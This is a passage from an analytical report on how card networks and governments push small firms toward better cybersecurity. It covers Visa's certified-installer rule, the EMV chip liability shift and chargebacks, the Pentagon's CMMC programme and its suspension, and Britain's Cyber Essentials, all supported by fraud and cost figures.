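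Even so, Visa probably gave up little. It stopped asking for a form that few people read and got a change in equipment in return. It is unclear how many small merchants took the offer, because Perez would not give numbers and Visa does not seem to have published any since. Many would have bought chip terminals anyway, since the card networks had just made merchants without them liable for counterfeit fraud.

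### Installers who let thieves in

A restaurant typically buys its till system from a local company, known as an integrator or reseller, that installs the software and later logs in over the internet to fix problems. Visa said in January 2016 that 80% of small-merchant breaches were associated with insecure installation and servicing by these companies. Perez mainly blamed "insecure remote access or insecure or common passwords". Some installers used the same login for many customers, so a thief who learned it at one restaurant could get into the others' systems.

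Small merchants had about 93% of the breaches Visa handled. If that figure and the 80% are both right, bad installation and servicing at small merchants contributed to about three-quarters of all those breaches (80% × 93% ≈ 74%). Visa did not break the 80% down, and in some cases an installer may have been only one of several causes.

According to Lambertson and Lee, the thieves in 2015 sent an installer's staff an email that seemed to come from LogMeIn, a service for controlling computers remotely. An employee who followed the link or opened the attachment gave away the company's login. The thieves then moved through the installer's network to its customers' tills and planted the malware that copies card data from memory. Some versions deleted themselves afterwards. Each stolen card was worth $20 to $60 on the black market, so stealing from a few restaurants could be worthwhile.

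Lambertson and Lee list five remedies, including changing default passwords, turning on remote access only when needed, and requiring two-step login, and rate all five as easy and free. But the restaurant owner had no reason to know that the installer had skipped them, and completing a self-assessment questionnaire (SAQ) would not have revealed it unless the owner asked the installer.

### The rule on certified installers

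The PCI Security Standards Council had trained and certified installers since 2012 under its Qualified Integrators and Resellers (QIR) scheme. In 2015 Visa began by recommending that merchants use only companies on the Council's list, which had six companies on it that June. Diana Greenhaw of Visa later said the company "saw almost no shift" from the advice, according to Stewart's *A Small-Merchant Security Program Makes Progress, But Not Without Some Grumbling*.

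So in October 2015 Visa turned the advice into a rule for acquirers in the United States and Canada. They had to make sure that new Level 4 merchants used only certified installers from 31 March 2016, and that all Level 4 merchants did so from 31 January 2017. When the acquirers asked for more time, Visa kept the 2017 deadline but reduced the March 2016 requirement to telling merchants about the rule.

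The number of certified companies grew quickly from almost nothing:

| Date | Certified companies |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | 6 |
| January 2016 | 62 |
| Mid-March 2016 | 108 |
| Summer 2016 | 242 |
| Early November 2016 | 281 |

The January figure comes from eMazzanti Technologies (2016), one of the original six, which was advertising how rare its certificate was. Stewart gives the March and summer figures, and *Visa's QIR Mandate* in Digital Transactions gives the last one. The same article cites an estimate by the consulting firm First Annapolis of at least several thousand resellers. If there were 3,000, then with less than three months left before the deadline, fewer than one in ten had a certificate. The 281 companies had 659 certified people between them. If only a million of the 5 million Level 4 merchants needed a certified installer, each certified person would have had about 1,500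 merchants to look after.

Installers complained about the exam. At the meeting Stewart covered, one said that 250 of the company's employees had taken it and about 60% had failed. At the normal price of $395 a person and $150 for a second attempt, certifying them would cost almost $100,000, plus about $22,500 for retakes. Shane Zaborac, who runs a till company in Washington state, failed the first time and got no score and no hint about what to study. The Council's Brandy Cumberland agreed that the exam was difficult but thought "the wrong people" were often taking it.

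The rule also had gaps. Visa's *Small Merchant Security Program* (2016) explains that the scheme was open only to companies working with payment software that had passed a separate security standard, so Visa exempted companies that supported other software. The tills this left out were arguably the riskier ones, although merchants remained responsible for ensuring that these suppliers worked securely.

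Nobody was in a position to enforce the certification requirement. Visa told Digital Transactions that it wanted acquirers to get installers certified because it did not know how many installers there were. Larry Brennan of Bank of America Merchant Services, the only large acquirer that would comment, said that acquirers were "really not involved" with installers, many of which are regional. He expected merchants who heard about the rule to press their installers to get certified, which was optimistic given how few small merchants knew even the standard. Greenhaw had already told installers that Visa had "no intention of proactively enforcing" the requirement unless there was a breach. John Maguire, whose company had put six technicians through the training and exam, called this disheartening.

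One member of Stewart's audience suggested that Visa charge merchants more per sale if they used uncertified installers, and Greenhaw said Visa would consider it. Financial incentives might have worked better than the rule. The Green Sheet describes a programme that the acquirer Vantiv started in 2015 to pay developers and dealers for building and selling tills with encryption, tokenisation and chip acceptance. More than 500 integrators and resellers enrolled, with "tens of thousands" of merchants between them. That is more companies than the whole certified list had in November 2016, though enrolling in a reward scheme is much easier than passing an exam.

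The Council made certification easier in March 2018. *The QIR Program is Changing* (Goodspeed, 2018) describes a shorter online course, a $100 fee, yearly renewal, and certificates for individuals instead of companies. The course now concentrated on remote access, passwords and software updates, whereas the earlier exam had covered much else. The PCI Security Standards Council (2018) said that fixing weaknesses in these three areas could prevent most merchant breaches.

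The Council updated the scheme for a newer software standard in 2023 and still lists certified people, with a warning that it does not endorse them. Visa's current data security page describes the Technology Innovation Program but does not mention the installer rule, so Visa may have dropped it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of breaches at shops with certified and uncertified installers.

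Visa now puts some duties on installers themselves. Under Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026), an integrator or reseller that suspects a breach must make sure Visa hears of it within three days, and Visa may require it to hire an approved forensic investigator. This gives installers a reason to be careful that they lacked when only the acquirer and the restaurant paid, but it still depends on somebody noticing the theft.

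### What happened to breaches

There is little evidence on whether encryption, tokenisation and hosted pages reduced breaches at small merchants. A good study would follow similar shops and compare those that changed their equipment with those that did not. Acquirers could run this study because they know which terminals their merchants use and which merchants have had a breach, but none seems to have published one.

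Breaches of shop tills became less common in the years after 2015. Verizon reported in its 2019 yearly data breach study, which is separate from its payment security report, that breaches of tills and card readers in retail were still declining, while thieves continued to attack online payment systems. This is consistent with the new equipment working, but chip cards spread at the same time and made stolen till data less valuable, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from encryption rather than chips. The study also covers retailers of all sizes, not only small ones.

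Hosted payment pages were supposed to protect online shops, but online theft has persisted. The card number is safe on the processor's server, but the customer still reaches the processor through the shop's website. SecurityMetrics' *Big Changes for SAQ A* explains that thieves can add a script to the page while the customer is paying, and that the script can attack the payment frame or cover it with a fake form. The customer then types the card number into the fake form without noticing. SecurityMetrics sells security services to merchants, so it benefits from such warnings, but the Council has also added scans and script rules to SAQ A, which suggests that the problem is real.

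Outsourcing the checkout still wasn't necessarily a mistake. A thief who broke into an online shop that stored card numbers could take all of them, including those from years earlier. Script theft collects only the numbers that customers enter while the script is running. The loss is probably smaller if someone finds the script quickly, but florists rarely look for one.

### One supplier and thousands of shops

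Some suppliers run the whole shop website, which takes security off the florist's hands but leaves the florist exposed if the supplier is breached. In September and October 2019 thieves altered a script that Volusion, a US company that runs online shops for other businesses, supplied to its customers' checkouts. The script copied card details as shoppers typed them. The security company Trend Micro counted more than 3,000 affected shops. The shop owners had not caused the breach and had no practical way to prevent it.

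A rough calculation shows how safe a shared supplier needs to be. Take 3,000 shops and the breach rate in Williams's study, about 1 in 9,600 a year. If each shop looks after itself, the group has about 0.3 known breaches a year:

3,000 ÷ 9,600 ≈ 0.3.

If the shops all depend on one supplier, and thieves get into every shop through that supplier once in a hundred years, they breach an average of 30 shops a year, about 100 times as many as if each shop handled its own security. To do no worse than the shops would alone, the supplier could have such a failure only once in 9,600 years.

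This calculation is too harsh on suppliers. Williams's rate includes only known breaches, and it averages in florists with simple terminals and little to steal. Shops that run their own checkouts must have a much higher rate. A large supplier is also more likely to notice a theft early, and a failure may not reach all its customers. But even if the true rate for independent shops were 50 times higher, one total failure every 192 years would cancel the benefit. The calculation counts shops, not stolen cards, so it ignores the difference between a month of new card numbers and a database of old ones.

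The advantage of relying on suppliers is that there are plausibly few enough of them to inspect. Visa's register listed about 3,400 approved service providers in 2015, according to Lambertson and Lee, while the United States alone had about 5 million small merchants. Moving a duty from small firms to their suppliers therefore makes sense only if someone checks the suppliers properly, and the installers are an example of what happens when nobody does.

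### Changing a default for everyone

A supplier can also improve security for all its customers at once by changing a setting. Google did this with two-step login, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone, after the password. It had offered the feature for years, but a Google engineer said in 2018 that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021 Google began switching it on for people who had not asked for it. By February 2022 it had done so for more than 150 million people, and it reported that the number of those accounts being broken into had halved.

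Google measured its own programme and published no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the drop. It also began with accounts whose owners had already supplied a phone number or another way to prove who they were, which were easier to switch than other accounts would have been. Still, fewer than one account in ten had adopted the feature after years of Google offering it, and the new default reached 150 million people within about a year.

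The thieves who broke into restaurants' systems through their installers used stolen passwords, which two-step login is meant to make useless. Visa tried to solve the problem by training and certifying several thousand installers individually. A handful of companies made the remote-access software those installers used. If those companies had required two-step login for every customer in 2015, they might have protected more restaurants than the certificates did, without restaurant owners having to learn about PCI DSS.

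## What moving the cost of fraud to merchants achieved

In October 2015 the US card networks made merchants pay for counterfeit-card fraud if they lacked a terminal that could read chip cards. Card issuers had mostly paid for it until then. No merchant had to fill in a form, and by June 2019 four in five US storefronts accepted chip cards. Counterfeit fraud fell steeply at the merchants that switched. But on debit cards from networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud per dollar spent in person was as high in 2021 as in 2015, probably in part because thieves had moved to the remaining terminals that could not read chips.

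### Who paid for a counterfeit card

The data on a card's magnetic stripe never changes, so a thief can copy it onto a blank card and use it in shops. A chip mostly prevents this by creating a new code for each purchase. Most other rich countries adopted chips in the 2000s, often because a government pushed for them. The US card networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that they would instead use a liability shift, a rule that moves a loss to whichever party failed to adopt a safeguard.

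Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, describe how the rule worked. Suppose a thief copies a customer's card and buys $200 of orchids from the florist with the copy:

| Customer's real card | Florist's terminal | Who lost the $200 before October 2015 | Who loses it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer | Issuer |
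| Stripe only | Reads chips | Issuer | Issuer |
| Chip | Stripe only | Issuer | Florist |
| Chip | Reads chips | Issuer | Issuer, if the thief gets away with it |

The loss reaches the florist as a chargeback, a reversal of the payment. The customer sees an unfamiliar $200 charge on a statement and reports it to the issuer. The issuer checks the network's rules and either accepts the loss or claims the money back. The network screens the claim and passes it to the acquirer, which takes $200 from the florist's account. The florist can contest the claim, and if the two sides still disagree, the network decides. Under the old rule, the florist would have kept the $200 and might never have heard that the card was counterfeit.

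Moving the cost of fraud to merchants needed no inspections, because the record of each sale shows whether the terminal read a chip or a stripe, and the issuer knows whether it put a chip in the card. The issuer also has a reason to pursue each case, because a claim gets its money back. An acquirer collecting PCI DSS questionnaires has much less to gain. An owner also can't avoid a chargeback by ticking "yes" on a questionnaire.

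### What an old terminal cost

Hayashi and colleagues collected data from companies that process card payments for a year before the shift and the year just after it. Merchants' losses from in-person fraud rose from about 1 cent to 7 cents per $100 of sales. Fraud on swiped cards did not rise nationally in that period, so most of the increase came from existing losses moving to merchants. In the second year merchants lost 9.24 cents per $100 on swiped sales and 0.02 cents on sales where a chip terminal read a chip card.

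The table applies these rates to a shop that swipes 10,000 cards a year at $40 a sale, roughly the average in the data.

| Type of merchant | Merchants' fraud loss per $100 swiped | Yearly loss for a shop swiping $400,000 | Share of in-person sales made by chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department, discount and clothing stores | 25.43 cents | $1,017 | 32% |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | 12.56 cents | $502 | 46% |
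| Travel | 8.96 cents | $358 | 18% |
| Restaurants and bars | 2.99 cents | $120 | 13% |
| All merchants | 9.24 cents | $370 | 26% |

A chip terminal would have cut the average shop's loss to less than a dollar a year. Two Florida merchants paid about $600 each for theirs. At that price, a terminal would pay for itself in about 20 months at the average shop and in five years at a restaurant. These figures are rough because the processors were not a representative sample and the rates leave out debit payments with a PIN, which had very little fraud.

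Restaurants had the lowest fraud losses and the lowest chip use, and both were higher at grocery and department stores. Hayashi and colleagues conclude that merchants with more to lose switched to chips sooner. That seems right, though the comparison covers only four groups of merchants, and chain supermarkets may have moved quickly for other reasons.

### How many small firms switched

Javelin Strategy and Research, a market research company, surveyed businesses with $100,000 to $10 million in yearly sales. The share that said they accepted chip cards, which use the EMV standard, rose from 11% in December 2013 to 22% in November 2014 and 46% in February 2016, according to Digital Transactions' *Chargebacks May Spur Small-Business Holdouts To Get EMV Terminals* (2016). Among the firms that still didn't accept them, the share that saw no business case for doing so fell from 33% in 2014 to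 8% in 2016. As a share of all firms surveyed, that is a fall from about 26% to about 4%.

Javelin published no comparison for the other reasons, which may have changed less. In 2016, 33% of firms that did not accept chip cards cited the cost and 17% cited the need for new hardware. Michael Moeser of Javelin thought most owners would eventually switch, saying, "All you need is one big, massive chargeback." More than half of the firms without chip acceptance planned to switch within a year, which would have raised the share accepting chip cards to about three-quarters.

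The 46% is probably too high. In its chip card update, Visa (2019) counted 392,000 US locations that had processed a chip payment within a month in September 2015, and 3.7 million in June 2019, which it put at 80% of storefronts. If the number of storefronts had not changed much, only about 8% took chip payments in September 2015, yet 22% of the small firms Javelin surveyed had said ten months earlier that they accepted chip cards. Many owners probably had a terminal with a chip slot that did not work yet.

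It is also hard to say how much of the switch the liability shift caused. Adoption had doubled before the rule took effect. Owners may have been preparing for it, but some would have replaced old terminals anyway. The best comparison is with fuel stations, because the networks had given pumps a later deadline. In the year after October 2015, chip payments made up 1% of fuel stations' in-person sales, against 13% to 46% in the other groups. Pumps are harder to replace than shop terminals, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

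Small firms responded much more to the rule that moved fraud costs to merchants than to the demand for yearly forms. Acquirers in Williams's 2014 study put PCI DSS compliance at 39% among the smallest merchants, a decade after the standard appeared. Chip terminals reached 80% of storefronts in under four years, although that figure includes chains, so the exact share among small firms is unclear.

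### Merchants who had bought the terminal and still paid

A merchant that bought a terminal also needed a processor to certify that the terminal could handle chip payments, and many processors did not do this for small merchants in time. Hayashi and colleagues say that processors may have served large merchants first.

Milam's Market, a family business with four grocery stores in Miami-Dade County, and its sister company Grove Liquors spent $20,000 on 33 chip terminals and installed them eight months early. They were still waiting for certification the following spring, according to Digital Transactions' *How EMV-Related Chargebacks Drove Florida Merchant Duo to Sue Networks And Issuers*. Between 1 October and 15 February they received 88 chargebacks, up from four in the same months a year earlier. The 88 cost more than $10,000 with fees.

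Max Milam, the chief executive, knew about the chip deadline but said, "we were never advised that such a significant cost would shift to us". Issuers had never disclosed their counterfeit fraud losses to merchants, so merchants could not estimate how much they would have to pay. A lobbying group for the networks and issuers replied that merchants had known about chip cards for five years.

The two firms sued the four networks in March 2016, alleging that they had illegally agreed to shift the liability in the same month and in nearly the same way. Visa then softened the rule. From July 2016 issuers could not charge back counterfeit purchases under $25, and from October they could charge back no more than ten per account. Both limits lasted until April 2018.

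The networks agreed to pay $231.7 million to merchants charged between October 2015 and September 2017, according to Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks*. The court did not decide whether the networks had broken the law. The judge gave the settlement final approval in April 2026, according to *Credit Card Chip Settlement* by Robbins LLP, the merchants' lawyers. A shop that had done everything asked of it in 2015 therefore waited more than ten years for compensation.

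### The delay for fuel stations

Fuel stations originally had until October 2017 to install pumps that read chips. In December 2016 Visa moved the deadline to October 2020, citing the fuel industry's "unique challenges" (Krebs on Security, 2016). During the pandemic Visa moved it again, to 17 April 2021. Until then, issuers continued to pay for most of the fraud at pumps. Visa made an exception for stations with excessive counterfeit fraud, whose acquirers faced chargebacks even before the deadline (Visa, 2020).

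Some stations were still not ready after the extra three and a half years. FUELIowa's *EMA Requests Card Networks to Extend Upcoming EMV Liability Shift Deadline* describes a trade group's request for another six months in 2021. Retailers in Arkansas were waiting six to ten weeks for equipment and another two or three for installation, and rural stations were short of technicians. Some owners had presumably put off ordering because the deadline had already moved twice.

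Thieves took advantage of the delay, and Digital Transactions reported that they were heavily targeting fuel stations now that most other retailers had chip terminals. They often hid a small device, called a skimmer, in a pump's card reader to copy the stripe of every card.

### Two accounts of what happened to fraud

Visa announced in 2019 that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had completed the switch to chips. The figure compares dollar losses in the three months to March 2019 with those in the three months to September 2015, just before the liability shift.

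A 2025 analysis of debit cards by the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, was much less favorable. It separated the "dual-message" networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, which traditionally relied on a signature, from "single-message" networks, which grew out of cash machines and traditionally relied on a PIN. On dual-message networks, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person spending (9 cents per $100) in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 in 2021. On single-message networks it fell from 3.2 to 1.7. In France and Australia the rate was about 0.1.

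Merchants were also bearing more of the losses. On dual-message networks in 2021, they lost 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person fraud of all kinds, while issuers lost 4.3 cents. Cardholders lost 2.5 cents, although neither the law nor the networks' rules had increased their liability. The Kansas City Fed suggests that issuers may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report fraud, but does not know the cause.

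### How both can be true

Visa's 87% applies only to merchants where chips handled at least 75% of in-person spending. Across all US merchants, Visa put the fall at 62%. These two figures make it possible to estimate what happened everywhere else. If the merchants that fully switched had *x* of the counterfeit fraud in 2015, and fraud at the others did not change, then

0.13*x* + (1 − *x*) = 0.38, so *x* ≈ 0.71.

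So if the merchants that switched had 71% of the fraud to begin with, fraud at the other merchants did not change. It grew if the switchers' starting share was higher and fell if it was lower. In the 71% case, about three-quarters of the counterfeit fraud left in 2019 was at merchants that had not fully switched.

Visa also counted credit and debit cards together. The Kansas City Fed could study only debit cards because the Federal Reserve stopped estimating these rates for credit cards after 2016, and the gains may have been larger on credit cards. Visa's comparison ends two years earlier, and the Kansas City Fed's rate was lower in 2017 than in 2021.

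The choice of measure matters too. Counterfeit fraud on dual-message debit cards looks quite different as a share of all spending, which includes online shopping:

| Year | Per $100 of all spending | Per $100 of in-person spending | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5.4 cents | 9.0 cents | $770 million |
| 2021 | 3.6 cents | 9.1 cents | $990 million |
| 2023 | 3.1 cents | 8.0 cents | $960 million |

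The shares of all spending come from the Federal Reserve's biennial reports, most recently *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. The in-person rate for 2023 uses the Kansas City Fed's method, and the totals apply large banks' fraud rates to all banks. Spending on these cards nearly doubled between 2015 and 2021, but much of the growth was online, where a counterfeit card is no use. The in-person rate therefore better measures what the switch achieved, and it barely changed. That rate rests on the assumption that large banks' customers shop in person as often as other banks' customers.

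Thieves also got around the chip by copying the stripe, which US chip cards still have, onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip. When the terminal fails to read the chip, it accepts the stripe, and the issuer generally bears the loss. But merchants bore about 62% of counterfeit losses on dual-message debit cards in 2021, and the rule generally makes them liable only when their terminal cannot read chips. This suggests that much of the fraud was still happening at old terminals, including fuel pumps, whose owners became liable that April.

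Visa's 87% figure is good evidence that a chip terminal protects the shop that installs it, but weak evidence that the terminals reduced counterfeit fraud across the country, because some thieves evidently went elsewhere.

Chip terminals also helped only against counterfeit cards. Fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled on dual-message debit networks, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100. A chip proves that a card is genuine but doesn't show whether the person holding it is the owner. Many other countries pair the chip with a PIN. The US dual-message networks asked for a signature instead, and dropped that requirement in 2018.

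### Why a chargeback worked better than a fine

The florist had little reason to worry about a fine for breaking PCI DSS, because known breaches were so rare. Chargebacks differed in almost every way that matters to a small firm.

| | Fine after a data breach | Chargeback for a counterfeit card |
|---|---|---|
| How often a shop with 10,000 card sales can expect one | About once in 9,600 years | About twice a year |
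| Expected yearly cost | About $2 | About $370 |
| What connects the loss to the shop | A forensic investigation | The record of one sale |
| What the owner has to do | Meet between 21 and 252 requirements, every year | Buy one terminal and have it certified |

The chargeback estimates use the average rates in Hayashi and colleagues' data, and the breach estimates come from Williams's study. Chargebacks would be rarer at a restaurant, but still far more common than known breaches.

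The frequency of losses probably matters most, because repeated losses get an owner's attention even if the owner does not know the rule. Many small merchants did not comply with PCI DSS because they did not know about it, but an owner who has never heard of the liability shift still notices when $200 disappears from the account, and again when it happens a few months later.

The loss also has to be visible and clearly the firm's own. A chargeback identifies the sale and the amount, which leaves less to dispute than at Cisero's, where examiners found no proof of a break-in. A recruitment agency whose software wrongly rejects an applicant will usually get no bill.

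The owner then needs something to buy that ends the problem. A chip terminal almost completely ended counterfeit fraud at the counter, and it kept working without a yearly form or renewal. If the networks had charged merchants for all card fraud, including online theft and stolen cards, a single purchase would not have been enough and the owner would again have had to work through a list.

Finally, someone has to be ready to sell the fix and make it work. Terminal makers were ready in 2015, but the companies that certified the terminals and the suppliers of fuel pumps were not. Merchants in Milam's position paid the same penalty as those who had ignored the deadline, and they could buy nothing more to stop it. The networks could have avoided this by charging a merchant only once its processor could certify its terminal.

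## Cybersecurity rules enforced by governments

The card networks moved the cost of fraud onto merchants without help from the state, but they have power only over firms bound by their contracts. Governments can also pass laws, fine firms and prosecute owners who lie on forms. Several have used such powers to make small firms protect data, but their results are not clearly better than the card networks'. The US Department of Defense relied on its contractors' own assurances for eight years while auditors found serious failures, and in July 2026 it suspended its plan for outside checks. Britain's security certificate is cheap, but few businesses hold one. US health regulators fine small medical practices so rarely that a typical practice can expect to lose less than a dollar a year.

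### Defence contractors who vouched for themselves

A machine shop with 15 employees might make brackets for a military aircraft, using drawings from a larger contractor. The drawings aren't classified, but the government doesn't want them published, and it calls such material controlled unclassified information. A defence contractor that keeps this material on its computers has to meet 110 security requirements, including two-step login, staff training and prompt software updates. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, wrote these requirements in a document called NIST SP 800-171. A contractor that holds only routine contract information has to meet 15 requirements.

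GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that about 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, roughly three-quarters of them small. Cybersecurity duties reach these small suppliers through a clause in their contracts, much as PCI DSS reaches small merchants.

For eight years the government mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal auditor, reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently apply the requirements. In 2022 the inspector general found violations at all ten research contractors it reviewed.

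The inspector general's sample of ten firms was tiny and may not have been random. Still, if half of all contractors had complied, the chance of finding no compliant firm in a random sample of ten would be about one in a thousand. The test was also strict if missing one of the 110 requirements was enough to fail it. Verizon's low figures for card security come from a test that is strict in the same way.

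These contractors risked more by answering falsely than a florist does, because under the False Claims Act the US government can recover three times its losses from a firm that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits outside assessors for the Pentagon, argues that self-assessment failed anyway. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also cites its own experience. Its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor", and it found the gaps only when it paid for a practice assessment and then underwent a government one. It blamed a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a problem to their managers may seem to be admitting that they did their jobs badly.

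An honest firm can therefore file a false answer, and the threat of prosecution does little to prevent mistakes the firm doesn't know it is making. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two surveys by security vendors that are consistent with this, with contractors growing more confident in their compliance but less able to prove it.

### An outside check that never became compulsory

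The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which adds few new security duties for most firms and mainly changes who checks the existing ones. It launched the program in 2020, simplified it after complaints about cost and complexity, and finished the rule in October 2024. It began writing the requirements into contracts on 10 November 2025, initially requiring only self-assessment. Outside assessments were due to start a year later.

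| Level | What the firm handles | Requirements | Who would have checked under the full plan | Who checks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The firm, every year | The firm, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside assessor every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise the firm | The firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical of that information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years | Suspended |

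At Level 2, the machine shop with the aircraft drawings would have needed an outside assessor to read its policies, interview staff and test some of its security measures before it could compete for a contract.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside checks. The announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and set up a task force to review the whole programme. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, over 1,100 organisations and individuals responded to the Pentagon's request for views, and more than half supported a pause and some reform. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in October.

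In late 2026 the main check on the machine shop is its own assessment, the same method that produced the failures of 2019 and 2022. The paperwork is now stricter. The Department of War's *About CMMC* explains that a firm must enter its results in a government database and affirm every year that it still complies, or its status lapses. A contract rule published in the Federal Register (2025) requires subcontractors to file too. The government still does some spot-checks.

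Under the scheme, a Level 2 firm that misses some requirements can get a conditional status and has 180 days to meet them. The same arrangement would suit card security, where a florist who admits to one missing item on the questionnaire fails and so has a reason not to admit it.

### Two official estimates of the cost

The Pentagon and the Small Business Administration (SBA), the US agency that represents small firms, have published very different figures for what Level 2 costs a small contractor.

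| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Self-assessment | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Preparing for the assessment, going through it and affirming the result | $32,819 every three years, plus $1,459 a year | About $102,000, of which about $31,000 goes to the assessor |
| SBA | All compliance costs | Up to about $388,600 | Up to about $593,800 |

The Pentagon's self-assessment figures come from Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), a law firm's summary. The figure for outside assessment comes from CSIS. The SBA's estimates come from SBA (2026), a news release that praises the suspension.

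The estimates differ mainly because the Pentagon left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. It reasoned that contractors should have met them years ago, so it should not count that cost again for a new rule about proof. The SBA's totals seem to include new equipment, software licences and security staff.

By the SBA's figures, a small firm that only assesses itself could still spend $388,600. About $355,000 of that would be for security work, after subtracting the Pentagon's estimate for the assessment. A firm that did this work when it was first due would avoid most of that cost now, so the SBA's argument against certification is also indirect evidence that many small contractors had never met the standard. The exceptions are firms bidding for defence work for the first time, whose complaint about the cost is fair.

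The suspension also saves less than the headlines suggest. If the machine shop still has to meet the same 110 requirements, it avoids at most $205,200 of the SBA's $593,800, about a third. It would save much more only if it also stopped the security work, which nobody in the government has said it may do.

The Pentagon expects a larger company to spend $40,691 on a Level 2 self-assessment and a small firm to spend about 80% as much, though the small firm has far fewer sales to spread the cost over.

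Whether a firm can afford to comply depends on how much defence work it does. If the machine shop earns $1 million a year from the Pentagon, a $102,000 outside assessment takes about 3.4% of that revenue over three years. If it earns $200,000, the share is 17%, probably more than its profit. The machine shop can go back to making tractor parts, whereas a florist can hardly stop taking cards. The SBA says the pressure caused many firms to leave defence work or consider leaving. Neither the SBA nor the Pentagon gave a count when announcing the suspension.

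Firms also have difficulty getting the money back. A firm on a fixed-price contract has to build the expense into its next bid, so it pays first and recovers the cost only if it wins. This favours firms that already hold contracts and have finished the work. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grant programmes that can help.

### Larger contractors that ask for too much

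The Pentagon had expected Level 1 to be enough for most small firms, but CSIS reports that large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from subcontractors that handled no sensitive information, in case they handled some later. The Pentagon made this worse by marking its documents inconsistently, so subcontractors could not always tell whether they had sensitive information.

Acquirers ask too little of small merchants, while large contractors ask too much of small suppliers. Both are protecting their own business. An acquirer loses a customer if it asks for too much, whereas a large contractor can usually find another machine shop and could lose its own contract over a careless one. A small firm that sells to a large one can therefore expect demands that go beyond the law. A recruitment agency could easily face such demands from corporate clients who are nervous about AI.

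### Too few assessors

The number of assessors grew quickly, but from a very low base. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. By August 2026, The Cyber AB reported more than 110 organisations and more than 1,100 assessors. About 2,000 contractors had received a Level 2 certificate since early 2025.

The SBA says the next phase would have obliged more than 120,000 small firms to seek compliance. Some of them could have assessed themselves, and it is unclear how many. Certificates were coming out at roughly 1,300 a year, so the rate of progress would have been hopeless under almost any assumption:

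| Share of the 120,000 firms needing an outside assessment | Time needed at the 2025–26 pace |
|---|---|
| All | About 90 years |
| One in four | About 23 years |
| One in ten | About 9 years |

This is unfair to the assessors, because few contractors needed a certificate yet and the number of assessors had nearly doubled in under a year. The Cyber AB expected there to be enough capacity by the end of 2028. But certificates last three years, so by then the assessors would have had to start reassessing the first contractors they certified.

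GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors in its cybersecurity certification programme. Officials said they could issue waivers, and GAO replied that too many waivers would defeat the programme's purpose. *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks* reports that a Pentagon audit found gaps in how the programme authorised its assessors, and that firms were already booking assessments months ahead.

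Visa had the same shortage of certified installers. Shortly before its deadline, fewer than one in ten resellers had a certificate. Visa kept the rule but told installers it would not enforce it proactively, whereas the Pentagon had stopped openly.

The Cyber AB argues that small firms can manage the standard, since about 80% of the assessment organisations are small and had to pass a government assessment themselves. This is weak evidence about machine shops, because assessment organisations sell security expertise, and The Cyber AB concedes that some candidates still failed.

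The firm's account of its own assessment is more useful. It said two-step login improved its security most, and that limits on what each user could reach, monitoring and software updates also helped. The documents helped least, and the firm had to write and maintain many of them in wording that would satisfy an assessor. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, similarly complained that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment captures only one moment. But self-assessment every three years has the same defect, and the government checks only selected firms.

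### Britain's five controls

The British government took a much simpler approach in 2014 with Cyber Essentials, a certificate that requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can use a firm's accounts, protection against malware, and up-to-date software. These are close to the controls The Cyber AB found most useful, but the certificate doesn't require most of the documents.

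For basic Cyber Essentials certification, the owner answers a questionnaire and an independent assessor marks it. Small shops' payment card questionnaires rarely get this check. The smallest firms pay a little over £300 a year. A more expensive version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical test of the firm's computers. The Pentagon estimates that an assessment by an outside organisation under the American scheme costs a small firm more than 200 times the basic Cyber Essentials fee, though it covers many more requirements and protects more valuable information.

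Since October 2014, firms have needed a Cyber Essentials certificate for some central government contracts, mainly those that involve personal data or certain IT services. The certificate is voluntary for other firms, and most don't get one. In the government's yearly survey of cyber breaches, only 12% of businesses knew of the scheme in 2024. Assessors issue tens of thousands of certificates a year. Britain has about 5.5 million businesses, and even among the 1.4 million or so with employees, only a few per cent can hold a current certificate.

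That is far below the 39% of small American merchants that acquirers counted as compliant with PCI DSS. The comparison is a little unfair, since PCI DSS is compulsory for every merchant and Cyber Essentials is optional for nearly everyone. Still, it suggests that a low price and a short list of requirements are not enough to attract small firms whose customers don't ask for the certificate.

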